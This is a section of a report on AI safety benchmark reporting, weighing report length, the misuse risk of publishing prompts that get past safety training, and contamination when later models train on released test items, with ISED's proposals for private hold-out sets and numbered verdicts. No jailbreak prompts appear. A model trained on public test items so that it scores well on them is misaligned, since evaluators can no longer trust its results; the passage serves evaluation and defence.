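### What full reporting costs

The least serious drawback is length. A comparison of 20 models under six conditions has 120 rates, each with its own counts and exclusions, and hardly anybody will read them all. The main text can give one rate per model with an interval, and a data file can hold the rest for the few readers who want to check the summary.

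Misuse is a stronger objection. Attackers could use a list of prompts that get past safety training, along with the models each prompt works on. Tests about weapons may also contain dangerous answers. ISED recommends openness by default but would withhold this material from the public. It would share it, where appropriate, with vetted recipients such as governments or the developer concerned. The public would get a description of how the evaluators made and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples.

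The third drawback is that later models may train on the published items. ISED suggests keeping part of every test private and using it as a control. If the tester split the items at random and a new model is unsafe on 2% of the public items but 9% of the private ones, the model has probably learned the public items. ISED argues that the private share has to be large, because developers can use the released items to generate many similar ones for training. It doesn't give an exact figure.

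Both serious objections are to releasing prompts and replies, and most of the checklist can be met without releasing either. A tester can number the items and publish only the verdicts. Readers can then see that model A failed item 47 in three of five runs without seeing what item 47 is, and they can still recalculate every rate, margin of error and average. If some of the prompts are already public, the numbering has to be random, or attackers could work out which of those prompts succeed.

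Readers can't check this way whether the items are any good or whether the judge labelled the replies correctly. A column of numbers would not have revealed, for example, that the older list of 160 "harmful" prompts included requests for dating-app tips. To check both points, the tester can let an independent group read a random sample of prompts and replies in confidence, then publish how many the group disagreed with. ISED sees a similar role for impartial outside bodies in keeping private test sets and running models on them.

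A company with good reasons to withhold its prompts can still publish the dates, settings and exclusions, the number of human labels, and its reasons for choosing the models. These details give an attacker very little help and can't contaminate anybody's training data.
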